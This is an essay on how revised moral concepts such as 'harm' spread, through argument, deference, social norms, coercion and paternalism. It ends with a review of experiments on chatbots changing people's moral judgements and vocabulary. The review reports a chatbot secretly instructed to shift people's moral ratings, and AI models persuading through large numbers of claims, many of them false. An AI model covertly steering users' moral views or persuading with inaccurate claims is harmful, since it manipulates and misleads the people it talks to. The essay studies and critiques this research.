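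When she asks what Leo wants to do about the harm, she also implies that the joke deserves some response. He can understand and weigh that without noticing anything about the word. So Levy's argument may well apply to her advice about what to do and still not apply to the change in Leo's concept, because he cannot receive a recommendation to revise a concept if he does not know that anyone is revising it.

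### Arguments that manipulate

Arguing openly for the wide sense would avoid this problem, but argument can manipulate too. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna, who is trying to persuade Bob of her strongly pro-choice view of abortion. Everything she says is true, relevant and sincere, but she withholds some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her view, because she thinks he would be wrong to do so.

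Breakey calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions:

1. The speaker aims to persuade someone of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows of accurate information that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves it out because she fears that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

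The last condition excuses lawyers and salespeople, because everyone expects them to argue for one side. A speaker is also not a rational manipulator if she runs out of time or spends most of it on what she considers the best evidence.

The counsellor could meet all five conditions. Suppose she gives a talk that states both senses of "harm" and argues that the wide one would protect pupils who shrug off contempt. She has read the experiments by Dakin and colleagues in which milder examples made harm-related concepts seem less serious. She suspects that pupils would count this finding against her proposal and thinks they would give it too much weight, so she leaves it out. Her pupils know that she is proposing a new sense, which cases it covers and why she favours it. They could look for drawbacks themselves, but they are unlikely to guess the results of a psychology experiment.

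Breakey argues that this is wrong because it disrespects the listener's consent, his capacity to reason and his right to run his own life. The method also depends on him not knowing about it, since Anna could hardly tell Bob that she was leaving out whatever he might misunderstand. Even if his new belief is true, he may abandon it when he comes across the missing facts. The pupils could similarly give up the wide sense, and lose some of their trust in the counsellor, when they read about the experiments.

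On an account that judges mistakes by the speaker's own standards, Anna can still count as manipulating Bob, even though she thinks that his new belief is true. She knows that he hasn't heard everything she expects him to find relevant, and that he believes he has. The strategist's pupils make a similar mistake when they assume that "harm" has its usual sense. In both cases, the speaker can sincerely believe that her conclusion is right and still rely on a listener's false belief about the conversation.

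The pupils' age matters. Breakey thinks adults may hold some evidence back from young children, because children have a weaker claim to make up their own minds and because good teaching gradually equips them to judge what their teachers did. He prefers to call this "rational curation". A teacher can justify simplifying "harm" for six-year-olds in this way. The counsellor has less justification for leaving things out with fourteen-year-olds, who can follow an argument about a word and may resent the omission when they grow up. The counsellor also has less excuse to plead a lack of time after a year of weekly meetings.

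### Persuasion that intrudes

A counsellor who held nothing back could still treat Leo badly. Suppose he tells her that he wants to spend the weekend deciding for himself whether Sam's joke was harm. On Saturday she sends him a long email with the best arguments for her view and the evidence on both sides, and on Sunday she sends another. Everything in the emails is honest, and he is free to reject it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who keeps offering unwelcome arguments about another person's decision seems to exert too much influence, but does not seem to manipulate.

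In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), George Tsai argued that rational persuasion can be objectionably paternalistic. Breakey quotes him as saying that it sometimes matters that a choice is one's own, not only that it is the right one. The counsellor's emails may help Leo reach a better view of harm but leave him feeling that she reached it for him.

In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) replies that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. He also argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is because it interferes with people's inquiries for the sake of their own knowledge or understanding. The disagreement depends partly on what the ideal includes. The weekend emails meet it if the speaker need only openly offer reasons that the listener can assess and reject, but not if the speaker must also give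 people time to think, though Leo's complaint is the same either way.

Time to think is especially important when someone proposes a new concept. If the counsellor told Leo that the last bus leaves at six, he could check the timetable. To judge whether "harm" should cover Sam's joke, he has to try the wider sense on other cases, including things he has said to Sam, and that takes longer than reading an email.

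## Spreading a concept through trusted speakers and social norms

People pick up most words by copying others, since nobody has time to examine every word carefully. With technical words, copying is the only sensible choice. Someone who wonders whether a dolphin is a fish asks a biologist, or reads a book by someone who did. This is deference, which means using a word as trusted speakers use it because they use it that way. Kitsik quotes Mark Pinder, who imagines a reformer exploiting deference by first winning over a high-profile group and then seeking out influential people in other communities.

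Deference to trusted speakers falls between arguing openly for a new sense of a term and using that sense without announcing it. Somebody has considered the reasons for the new sense, but most of the people who use it have not.

### Following a usage because others do

The philosopher Christian Nimtz has described this route in detail, drawing on Cristina Bicchieri's theory of social norms. Bicchieri uses the term "reference network" for the people someone looks to in a given matter. A rule is a social norm in a community if most people follow it because they believe that most of their reference network follows it and that most of the network thinks one ought to. For example, villagers may follow a tiresome hygiene rule because their leaders follow it and insist on it. A villager who would follow it whatever the leaders did, because she thinks it is right, is following a moral norm instead.

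A norm can therefore depend on the convictions of very few people. Suppose a school counsellor wants all 600 pupils to use "harm" for any demeaning treatment, and she convinces 18 of the 20 older pupils who act as mentors. Another 400 pupils hear the mentors use the word this way, infer that the mentors expect everyone to do so, and start doing it too. The wide sense is now the norm at the school, although only 3% of the pupils are convinced it is right. The figure could even be zero. If every mentor has private doubts but thinks the others have none, they may all keep using the word this way, and their listeners won't be able to tell that they have doubts.

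Bicchieri thinks people comply with norms because they fear sanctions, want to please others, or recognise that what others expect of them is reasonable. Nimtz builds on the last of these. He calls it "oblique motivation" when someone follows a rule because others seem to have legitimate grounds for it, though she has not concluded that they are right. For example, a pupil might think the mentors know more about bullying than she does, or find their arguments good but not quite convincing, or think that people can reasonably differ over such words and see no strong reason to refuse.

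Nimtz's procedure for spreading a new usage has four steps:

1. Find a group that accepts the usage or leans towards it, and that most speakers look to or could be persuaded to look to.
2. Convince the group's members that people ought to adopt the usage.
3. Convince most other speakers to take the group as their guide, and tell them that its members follow the usage and think one ought to.
4. Convince these speakers that the group has good reasons for its view.

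The procedure saves effort because it is easier to convince someone that another person's view is legitimate than that it is correct. Nimtz admits that people who rely on oblique motivation may be less than ideally rational, especially if they could have made up their own minds but didn't bother to. He also concedes that the procedure will not work for words like "liberal", which divide political camps, because the camps share no reference network.

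Nimtz is otherwise optimistic. Koslow argued that ordinary communicative pressures tend to push a word back towards its old meaning, and Nimtz replies that she leaves out the pressure that reformers add. His example is smoking in pubs, which legislatures stopped even though smokers' habits alone would have suggested that nobody could. The point is fair, but the bans were backed by legal penalties, which a norm that relies on conviction lacks. His main evidence that social norms can also change habits comes from campaigns to get people to build and use latrines. He expects norms to work even better for language, because people can easily adjust or reverse how they talk. But the same ease might make a new usage short-lived. Pupils also cannot see which concept a classmate has in mind when she says "harm", the way villagers can see whether a neighbour has built a latrine.

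The classmate may not be sure herself. Someone who defers to others about what counts as a "fish" can ask a biologist about a doubtful case, but "harm" has no recognised experts. A pupil who has only the mentors' example has to guess whether a sarcastic remark counts as harm, and she may well rely on her old concept to decide.

### The same route with threats

Nimtz also describes a "dark template", which spreads a usage through a similar group but relies on threats. Some like-minded people agree that they are the proper authority on a word and that refusing to follow their usage is intolerable. They adopt the usage, present themselves to the public as the authority, and warn that anyone who refuses, or who looks to someone else for guidance, may face a campaign of public shaming. They don't need a ministry or a company to do this. Nimtz thinks the dark template may often work better than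 persuasion. He rejects it as a general procedure because it invites abuse, though he allows that a particular campaign might do some good.

The two procedures can be hard to tell apart in practice. At the third step of the persuasive version, the counsellor tells pupils that the mentors think everyone ought to use "harm" in the wide sense. A pupil may then wonder what the mentors will think of her if she doesn't. Nimtz accepts that such worries will partly drive real cases, even if the reformer uses only arguments. The counsellor could ask the mentors to say that they don't mind how others talk, but this would probably weaken the norm, which depends on pupils believing that the mentors think everyone ought to comply.

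### Nimtz's objection to Queloz and Bieber

Queloz and Bieber wrote of "inherent tensions" between overcoming the implementation challenge and the ideals of liberal democracy. Nimtz grants that central control over concepts would be dangerous, but objects that Queloz and Bieber have shown the danger of only one method. To show that the tension is inherent, they would have to consider the other methods or identify a danger that all methods share. Nimtz's own procedure needs no central authority and uses persuasion at every step.

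Nimtz is right that the danger depends on the method, but this does little to weaken Queloz and Bieber's conclusion. Outside the extreme case, they conclude only that there are pro tanto reasons to keep conceptual change difficult by making it require persuasion. A reformer who honestly follows Nimtz's four steps has to persuade people and can fail at any point, so Queloz and Bieber could welcome the procedure as an example of what they recommend.

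Nimtz thinks the procedure can succeed in a large community whose members take little interest in the matter. If it works as well as he hopes, someone who wanted to change how a country uses "fair" might have to persuade only the few people whom the country follows on questions of fairness. The disagreement then returns, because Queloz and Bieber's liberal worry that anyone who can install a good concept can also install a bad one applies to these few people and to whoever can win them over.

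The worry is more serious in some networks than in others. If all the pupils look to the same 20 mentors, the mentors have a lot of power over the word, but if each pupil looks to a couple of friends, who look to other friends, nobody has much. Nimtz points out that reference networks can take either form. But a counsellor can meet with 20 mentors much more easily than with several hundred friends, so reformers will tend to use his procedure where influence is concentrated.

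### Control without consultation

Even if such a campaign is no threat to democracy, the people it targets may object to it. Kitsik considers reformers who spread a concept because they want to improve how other people think. She calls this "paternalistic cognitive engineering" when it meets three conditions:

1. The reformer deliberately shapes how people form beliefs, using assumptions about how their minds work, in a way they could reasonably regard as violating their sovereignty over their own thinking.
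2. She does not consult them, or she asks them and then does not listen.
3. She aims to improve their thinking, which includes what they notice as well as what they believe.

To meet the first condition, a complaint of intrusion must be reasonable, since people sometimes feel intruded on even when someone politely challenges their politics with good arguments. Kitsik thinks the complaint is reasonable when a reformer takes significant control of people's thinking but could have openly persuaded, informed or educated them instead. Open methods count as available even if they are slower, more expensive and somewhat less effective. For example, courts sometimes keep a defendant's past crimes from jurors, who tend to make too much of them. Because a court could warn jurors about this bias instead, jurors could reasonably feel that the court had taken too much control, even if withholding the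 evidence was justified overall.

Kitsik applies the same test to the doctor who mentions only the 99% survival rate. Even if Levy is right that this wording gives the patient a reason, the doctor could have left her more control over her decision by explicitly recommending the operation and giving the figures and his reasoning. For Kitsik, the wrong is therefore excessive control, which one person can exert over another without bypassing her reason. This matters for deference, because learning what the mentors think gives a pupil a reason of a sort.

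Defenders of such methods may reply that something will shape people's concepts anyway, so it might as well be a benevolent reformer. Kitsik answers that reformers can also teach people how concepts affect their thinking and offer suggestions for them to accept or refuse. Reformers also can't assume that nobody minds these methods. Many people like unexpected hugs, but that doesn't entitle anyone to hug a stranger whose preference they don't know.

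Her objection is pro tanto, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it, and she illustrates this with two imaginary campaigns. In one, activists want sports fans to stop using "rape" as a metaphor for a crushing defeat, because the metaphor suggests that victims have been humiliated and should have fought harder. The activists publish arguments, but they also unfriend people who use the metaphor, recruit influencers and lobby editors. She thinks they are plausibly justified because the ideas they oppose are clearly false and harmful, arguments seldom change misogynistic attitudes, and the metaphor often insults victims.

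In the other campaign, activists want everyone to use "man" and "woman" as Haslanger proposed, to draw attention to inequality. They lobby dictionary compilers and institutions, talk as if the words already had the new meanings, and dismiss objections as conservative backlash. Kitsik finds this campaign harder to justify because the activists rely less on persuasion, and because people who care about gender equality may reasonably want these words to emphasise something else, such as gender identity.

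The campaign she favours uses social punishment, as Nimtz's dark template does. Nimtz allows that such a campaign can do some good, so the two philosophers need not disagree about it. But reformers tend to think their own cause is the exception. The counsellor would probably compare herself to the activists who oppose the metaphor. By Kitsik's criteria, she is closer to those who want to revise gender terms, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a joke Leo had forgotten by lunch counts as harm.

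### Whether Nimtz's procedure consults people

Kitsik cites Nimtz's strategy as non-consultative for the speakers who adopt the new usage without being rationally convinced to. Nimtz replies that she has overlooked her own standard, which contrasts paternalism with explicit rational persuasion. He argues that his procedure persuades everyone of something. It persuades the mentors that the usage is right, and the other pupils that the mentors are worth following and have good reasons.

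But reasons to trust the mentors are not reasons to adopt the concept. To consult the pupils, in Kitsik's sense, the counsellor would have to offer them the revised concept as a way of improving their thinking, explain its aims and how it is supposed to work, and leave them free to refuse. Nimtz's procedure allows this but does not require it. She could consult the pupils by telling an assembly that she and the mentors want to widen "harm", saying which cases would newly count as harm, and summarising the reasons that convinced the mentors. She could also follow the procedure without consulting them, by saying only that the mentors have thought hard about bullying and that this is how they talk.

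The procedure is also less of a shortcut for moral words than for technical ones. Mentioning biologists' training is usually enough to show that they have good reasons for their use of "fish", since people already accept that the training makes them better at classifying animals. A mentor has no comparable training in what to call harm. To show that the mentors' reasons are good, the counsellor would probably have to state them, and then she would be arguing for the concept itself. If she mentions only that pupils admire the mentors, she gives the pupils a motive to conform but hardly any evidence that the mentors are right. Done honestly, the procedure comes close to ordinary persuasion, although it is still easier because pupils need only find the reasons respectable, not conclusive.

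### Governing a shared language together

Kitsik, in *Epistemic Environmentalism and Autonomy*, proposes an alternative in which the people who use a concept revise it themselves. She understands autonomy as governing one's own beliefs and gives three reasons to respect it. It is a right, because others should not govern our beliefs for us. It is an ideal, because governing them well is part of a good life. It is a duty, because a community suffers when its members think carelessly.

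She uses a case from Daniella Meehan to show why the right is not enough. Harry's flatmate gets him a discount on a reliable newspaper and leaves neutral news programmes playing on the television. Harry may end up better informed, but even if his flatmate has not violated his rights, Harry has not become better at judging what he reads or done his share of the work. Similarly, people who simply absorb a good concept from their surroundings have not learned to assess concepts for themselves.

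In "participatory conceptual engineering", people openly discuss how to improve their shared language, mainly to govern their own thinking. The discussion can be as modest as a man in the pub asking his friends why they would use "sexual harassment" only for things a boss does at work. Kitsik prefers this to redefining a word privately, because the old concept tends to keep guiding the thoughts of someone who hears others use it, so helping to change how everyone talks is an indirect way of changing one's own habits.

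One difficulty is that a single speaker has very little influence on a shared language. Kitsik replies that people can exercise control with the help of others, and that the duty requires only reasonable efforts. This keeps the duty from being too demanding, but it doesn't show that everyone who takes part governs their own beliefs. If the friends in the pub settle on the narrow sense after a fair discussion, the man who argued against it will go on hearing a usage he rejected, and people who were not there will hear it too. Even if the participants aim only to govern themselves, they influence how others think by changing a shared language.

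Kitsik accepts that including people who know less about a subject may sometimes make the discussion worse, but she thinks the gain in autonomy may be worth it. She gives only general advice on how to bring such discussions about, which is to teach children to engage respectfully with people who disagree with them and to make public debate more equal. She also recognises that nobody can join every discussion, so people will still defer to others about most words, and she asks them to choose carefully whom to follow.

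### Losing the standing to object

Taking part in a discussion does little good if others don't take what one says seriously. In *Agency, Power, and Injustice in Metalinguistic Disagreement*, Podosky complains that philosophers tend to imagine disputes over words as disputes between equals. In one of his examples, a sous-chef says that cows aren't food because they are persons. The head chef answers that they are on menus everywhere, then loses patience and declares that in her restaurant cows are food. The sous-chef says, "Yes, chef." Both could give reasons, but only the head chef could end the dispute with an order.

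Unequal control over a term's meaning can be fair, as when a junior doctor accepts a senior doctor's use of a medical term. Podosky calls the inequality "metalinguistic injustice" when it comes from prejudice against a social group. Suppose a woman tells a male colleague that he has just sexually harassed her by brushing against her. He tells her not to be so sensitive, because that is too trivial to count. In a workplace where people see men as more objective, his reply may be enough to make her doubt her concept of harassment, even though he hasn't threatened her or given her much of a reason. Another woman might say very little because she has come to doubt her own reliability. Nobody then disbelieves her, but she still has no influence on what the term will mean.

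Nimtz's procedure directs reformers to people whom others already defer to, and prejudice partly determines who those people are. In *Barriers to Change, Possibilities for Resistance*, Podosky (2021) concludes that disputes over words tend to favour dominant speakers and existing concepts, so marginalised people are very unlikely to spread a revised concept by arguing for it in conversation. His main examples are invented, so they cannot show how often this happens. The term "sexual harassment" did spread, but lawsuits and organised campaigns did much to spread it, which fits his advice to look beyond individual persuasion.

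Some people promote a definition without caring whether it is a good one. In *Conceptual Domination*, Shields (2021) gives that name to attempts to impose a concept through institutional authority because it serves interests that have nothing to do with finding the best concept. One example is a 2017 bill in the US Congress that lobbyists for multi-level marketing companies helped to draft. These companies sell through distributors, who can also earn money by recruiting more distributors. The bill defined a pyramid scheme as a plan that pays people for recruitment rather than primarily for sales to "ultimate users", but it counted the distributors themselves as ultimate users. A company could therefore avoid the label even if nobody outside it ever bought anything. The bill's supporters said in public that it would protect consumers.

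Shields lists four signs of conceptual domination: markedly poor reasoning, using authority to settle the dispute, avoiding debate with others qualified to judge, and hiding one's interests. None is conclusive, and people can be wrong about their own motives. Consultation can also be a pretence, as when a manager holds regular meetings, appears to listen attentively and then ignores everything the staff said. Kitsik would not call this consultation, since she requires that people be listened to as well as asked.

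Shields thinks excluding people from a dispute is domination only when they are entitled to a say in it, so cell biologists may decide what counts as cell death without asking the public. In a referendum on whether "marriage" should cover same-sex couples, every voter is entitled to a say. "Harm" in a school rule seems closer to "marriage" than to "cell death", because the pupils have to live by the rule and know things about their own friendships that the counsellor and the mentors do not.

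Arguing with someone who is not interested in the best concept may be pointless, and it can make them look sincere. Shields suggests it may be better to expose their interests or organise against them, unless an undecided audience is listening. A pupil who suspects that the counsellor has already made up her mind might therefore do better to raise objections with the other pupils.

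## What experiments show about AI systems changing moral judgement and vocabulary

An AI assistant can talk to millions of people and use a moral word the same way with all of them. Researchers have shown that conversations with chatbots can change people's moral judgements, and that words chatbots favour turn up in people's own speech. No published study seems to have tested whether a chatbot can change what people mean by a moral word, but some existing experiments suggest whether chatbots influence people through reasons, through advice that people follow without reasons, or through wording alone.

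### Two chatbots with opposite moral theories

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, made two chatbots from GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 large language model (LLM). They gave one of them deontological principles, which judge an act by whether it follows moral rules, such as the rule against killing an innocent person, even if breaking the rule would do more good. They gave the other utilitarian principles, which favour whichever act produces the most well-being overall.

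The researchers measured how far people leaned towards each theory using process dissociation, a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. Someone may accept killing one person to save five out of concern for the five, or because killing doesn't bother them much. The method separates these two reasons, which a count of how often people accept harmful acts would not. It uses 20 dilemmas. In ten of them, a harmful act produces a greater good, so the theories conflict. In the other ten, a similar act achieves too little to justify it, so both theories reject it.

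The method assumes that consequences decide a person's answer with probability U. When they don't, the person rejects the harm on principle with probability D, and otherwise accepts it. This gives two equations:

- share of harmful acts rejected when the theories agree = U + (1 − U) × D
- share of harmful acts rejected when the theories conflict = (1 − U) × D

The utilitarian inclination, U, is the share of acts a person rejects when the theories agree minus the share they reject when the theories conflict. The deontological inclination, D, is the second share divided by 1 − U. For example, someone who rejects nine of the ten acts when the theories agree and six of the ten when they conflict has U = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and D = 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86.

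In the first study, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed each dilemma with it, in about two and a half exchanges on average, and then gave their own verdict. Two weeks after that, they answered the same dilemmas alone again. The groups hardly differed at the start but differed clearly after the conversations.

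| Difference between the groups (d) | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological inclination | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian inclination | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Just after the conversations, the average deontological score, on a rescaled measure, was 0.60 in the deontological chatbot's group and −0.30 in the other group. The spread was about 1, so d was about 0.90. If the scores follow bell curves, a random person from the first group would then outscore a random person from the second about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Two weeks later d was 0.53, which corresponds to about 65%.

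Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it promoted and left the other roughly unchanged. Lyu and colleagues take the later results as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. They may be right, but the participants saw the same 20 dilemmas all three times, so some may have remembered the verdicts they reached with the chatbot. New dilemmas at the end would have been a better test of whether people had internalised the arguments.

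The second study assigned 274 Americans to one of the chatbots or to a control group that answered the dilemmas alone. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot had a stronger deontological inclination (d = 0.77) and a weaker utilitarian one (d = −0.75). The utilitarian chatbot strengthened the utilitarian inclination (d = 0.67) and made little difference to the deontological one. Because the control group had no chatbot, this comparison can't separate the effect of the moral principles from the effect of discussing the dilemmas with anyone. The first study is stronger on this point because both groups had conversations and moved in different directions.

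Participants then considered 11 proposed policies, including abortion on request, compulsory organ donation, a ban on most private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. The researchers estimated how much the chatbots' influence on people's moral inclinations had in turn changed their views of these policies. By this estimate, the deontological chatbot made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 and lowered their agreement with all of them except the death penalty. The reductions were between about 0.2 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry about breaking moral rules prefer to leave the law as it is, whereas people who care about consequences still disagree about what those consequences will be.

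These policy effects are less certain than the changes in inclination. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but could not randomly assign inclinations, so something else about the conversations may have affected both the inclinations and the policy views.

### Why a changed verdict may leave the concept alone

Because the conversations in these studies combined several kinds of influence, the studies cannot show why a participant moved towards utilitarianism. The participant may have found the chatbot's arguments convincing, trusted its opinion, or picked up its way of describing the cases.

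It also measured only whether participants judged an act appropriate, not what they meant by a word. A woman who used to reject killing one person to save five, and now accepts it, presumably still thinks that the person who dies is harmed. She has changed her mind about when harm is justified, but her concept of harm could be the same as before.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Hong Kong in which 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Participants discussed four cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. Among participants whom the persuasive chatbot pushed towards stricter judgement on some cases and leniency on others,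 ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Both changes were still present two weeks later.

But the chatbot argued for strictness when someone's first rating was below the midpoint and for leniency when it was above. Ratings would tend to move in these directions anyway. Someone whose settled view is 4.5 but who happens to answer 3 will probably give a higher number next time. In the neutral condition, these shifts could cancel out because it included both high and low first ratings. Teng and colleagues say their further analyses rule this explanation out, but choosing the direction at random would have been more convincing.

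They also found that participants rated the two chatbots as equally convincing, and concluded that people had not noticed the attempt to influence them. The ratings are weak evidence for that conclusion, since a person can notice that someone is arguing for a view without finding them especially convincing.

### Persuasion by large numbers of claims

Most research on persuasive AI concerns political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. When a model was instructed only to be as persuasive as it could, people's agreement with the position it argued for rose by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. When it was instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence, agreement rose by 10.6 points. Tailoring the conversation to information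 about the person added less than one point. Models instructed to use moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, were less persuasive than those given only the basic instruction.

The most persuasive conversations contained the most checkable claims, but a larger share of those claims were false. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The false claims may not have added to its persuasiveness. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive.

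Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several models with elite debaters, including four world champions. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They also wrote more, averaging 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

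Across the kinds of persuader in these experiments, the total number of claims predicted the effect on opinions better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether listeners thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

People received claims they could assess and reject, which looks like persuasion by reasons, but it is less clear whether they did assess them. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the effect of the number of claims. Every claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. In the last case, they would be judging the quantity of the evidence without weighing its content.

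It is also unclear how much of this would carry over to a revised concept. A model arguing about rail fares can cite dozens of figures, but no figure can settle whether "harm" should cover contempt that leaves nobody worse off. The model could still cite many studies on the effects of bullying, and a listener might be impressed without noticing that the studies concern harm in the ordinary sense.

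*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30% of participants completely reversed their judgement on dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save others after reading counterarguments from a language model. There was no comparison with the same kind of argument from a person, so the result doesn't show that the model had any special influence.

### Advice without an argument

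People sometimes change a moral judgement without being given a reason. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) analyses answers from 1,269 people about whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Some saw an argument with the advice, and others saw only the recommendation. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

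| Share who said that pushing was right | Advised to sacrifice one, with argument | Advised to sacrifice one, no argument | Advised against, with argument | Advised against, no argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |
| Advice from a moral advisor | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |

The advice had a very large effect, and the argument for it added almost nothing. People seemed to defer to the advice, but perhaps not because they trusted its source. They followed ChatGPT about as readily as the moral advisor, even though, among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated their advisor's moral authority lower. Krügel and colleagues think people welcomed any way out of a painful choice. If so, advice might have less effect on how people use a word like "harm", which most use every day without anguish.

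In real conversations, users can seem to be simply deferring to the assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of how people use AI assistants, describes a group of long conversations in which users repeatedly asked whether their spending, dating or career decisions were acceptable. The assistant told them what they "should" and "must" do, and users often adopted its moral language as their own standard. These users were looking for guidance, so they may have been unusually ready to accept it. There was also no comparison group, so we can't tell how they would have described their lives without the assistant.

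*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing classification without argument, though it did not concern morality. The 410 participants sorted excerpts from community discussions under themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw labels suggested by a language model, with no explanation. They tended to accept the suggestions, so their labels matched the model's more closely than those of people who worked alone. They also felt more confident about their answers.

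This resembles what the counsellor does when she calls a joke "harm" and moves on. But Schroeder and colleagues did not ask participants to label more excerpts without help, so we don't know whether they learned a broader or narrower category or accepted each suggestion because it seemed good enough for that excerpt.

### Words that people pick up

Evidence about wording alone comes mostly from words with no moral content. Language models overuse certain words, most famously "delve", which makes their influence easier to trace. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 15 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, which implies that scientists used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. This shows how much text models now help to write, but not that the scientists' own vocabulary has changed, because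 a scientist can paste in "delve" without saying it.

Unscripted speech is better evidence of changes in people's vocabulary. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared word use in science and technology podcasts from before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022, using a sample of 22 million words. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less common, with a moderate increase overall. Their synonyms showed no clear trend. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change or the words were becoming more popular anyway.

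A much larger analysis makes a causal link more plausible. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since expanded) studied 737,083 hours of podcasts. It estimated how often speakers would have used each word without ChatGPT by tracking other words that had followed a similar pattern before its release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate. It later fell below the estimate, after the word had become known as a mark of AI writing and newer models had stopped favouring it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than predicted.

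Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates the effect of wording better than any other study here. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people read descriptions from a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", without recommending it or giving any reason to prefer it. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

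The participants had learned a different name for something they could already classify. The counsellor's pupils would have the harder task of applying a familiar word to cases they used to leave out. They may feel that "harm" doesn't fit a forgotten joke, whereas switching from "cup" to "mug" requires no change of judgement. The experiment also ended within a single session, so it provides little evidence of how long such habits last.

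People seem to copy chatbots' wording about as much as they copy one another's. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) examined real conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. For each of 100 common nouns, she measured how much more likely a speaker was to use the noun if the other speaker had just used it. The average increase was 14 percentage points for users and 44 for ChatGPT, compared with 10 to 13 in conversations between people. An ordinary assistant may therefore adopt its user's sense of "harm" more often than the user adopts the assistant's, unless its developer has trained it to keep to one sense.

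There may be limits to what people and models can develop together. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that person-model pairs do not form shared conventions the way pairs of people do. This need not conflict with the synonym experiment, because one speaker can copy a partner's word without the partner changing anything, whereas forming a convention requires both to keep adjusting.

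### Measuring what people count as harm

A test of concept change would need a measure of the concept, and psychologists already have a scale that comes close. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* (McGrath and Haslam, 2020) presents 40 short stories about possible cases of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. In one, Arlene's colleagues sometimes still play practical jokes on her after she has asked them to stop. Readers rate on a six-point scale how much they agree that this is an example of bullying. People who accept more of the stories as examples are scored as having broader concepts. The scale covers related concepts rather than the word "harm" itself, but researchers could write stories about harm in the same format.

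The timing of the test also matters, because someone who has just spent an hour with a chatbot may answer in its terms without having adopted them. The philosophers Landes and Reuter therefore test people's concepts some time after trying to change them, without telling them that the two are connected. Using this method, they found that they had brought online participants' concept of a planet into line with the experts' concept, but had failed to do the same with "dinosaur".

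### An experiment to separate the routes

Suppose researchers ask adults to spend 20 minutes a day for five days writing summaries of incidents at an imaginary school, with help from an AI assistant. In some incidents, one pupil treats another with contempt, and the text makes clear that the second pupil was unaffected. The researchers randomly assign participants to four conditions that differ in how the assistant handles these incidents.

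| Condition | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Comparison | It writes "the incident" and never uses "harm" |
| Wording | It calls the contempt "harm" throughout, without comment |
| Deference | It states once a day that it counts such contempt as harm, gives no reason, and otherwise writes "the incident" |
| Reasons | It sets out arguments for and against counting such contempt as harm, takes no side, and otherwise writes "the incident" |

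The assistant's messages should have the same length and the same number of checkable claims in every condition, because the political experiments suggest that quantity alone can persuade people.

Two weeks later, participants receive what looks like an unrelated survey with 30 new stories. Ten describe injuries or lasting distress, ten describe contempt with no ill effect, and ten describe something dull or inconvenient. Participants rate how far they agree that the person in each story was harmed. The main outcome is the average rating for the contempt stories, compared with that of the comparison group. If ratings rise for the dull stories as well, participants have probably just become readier to call anything "harm".

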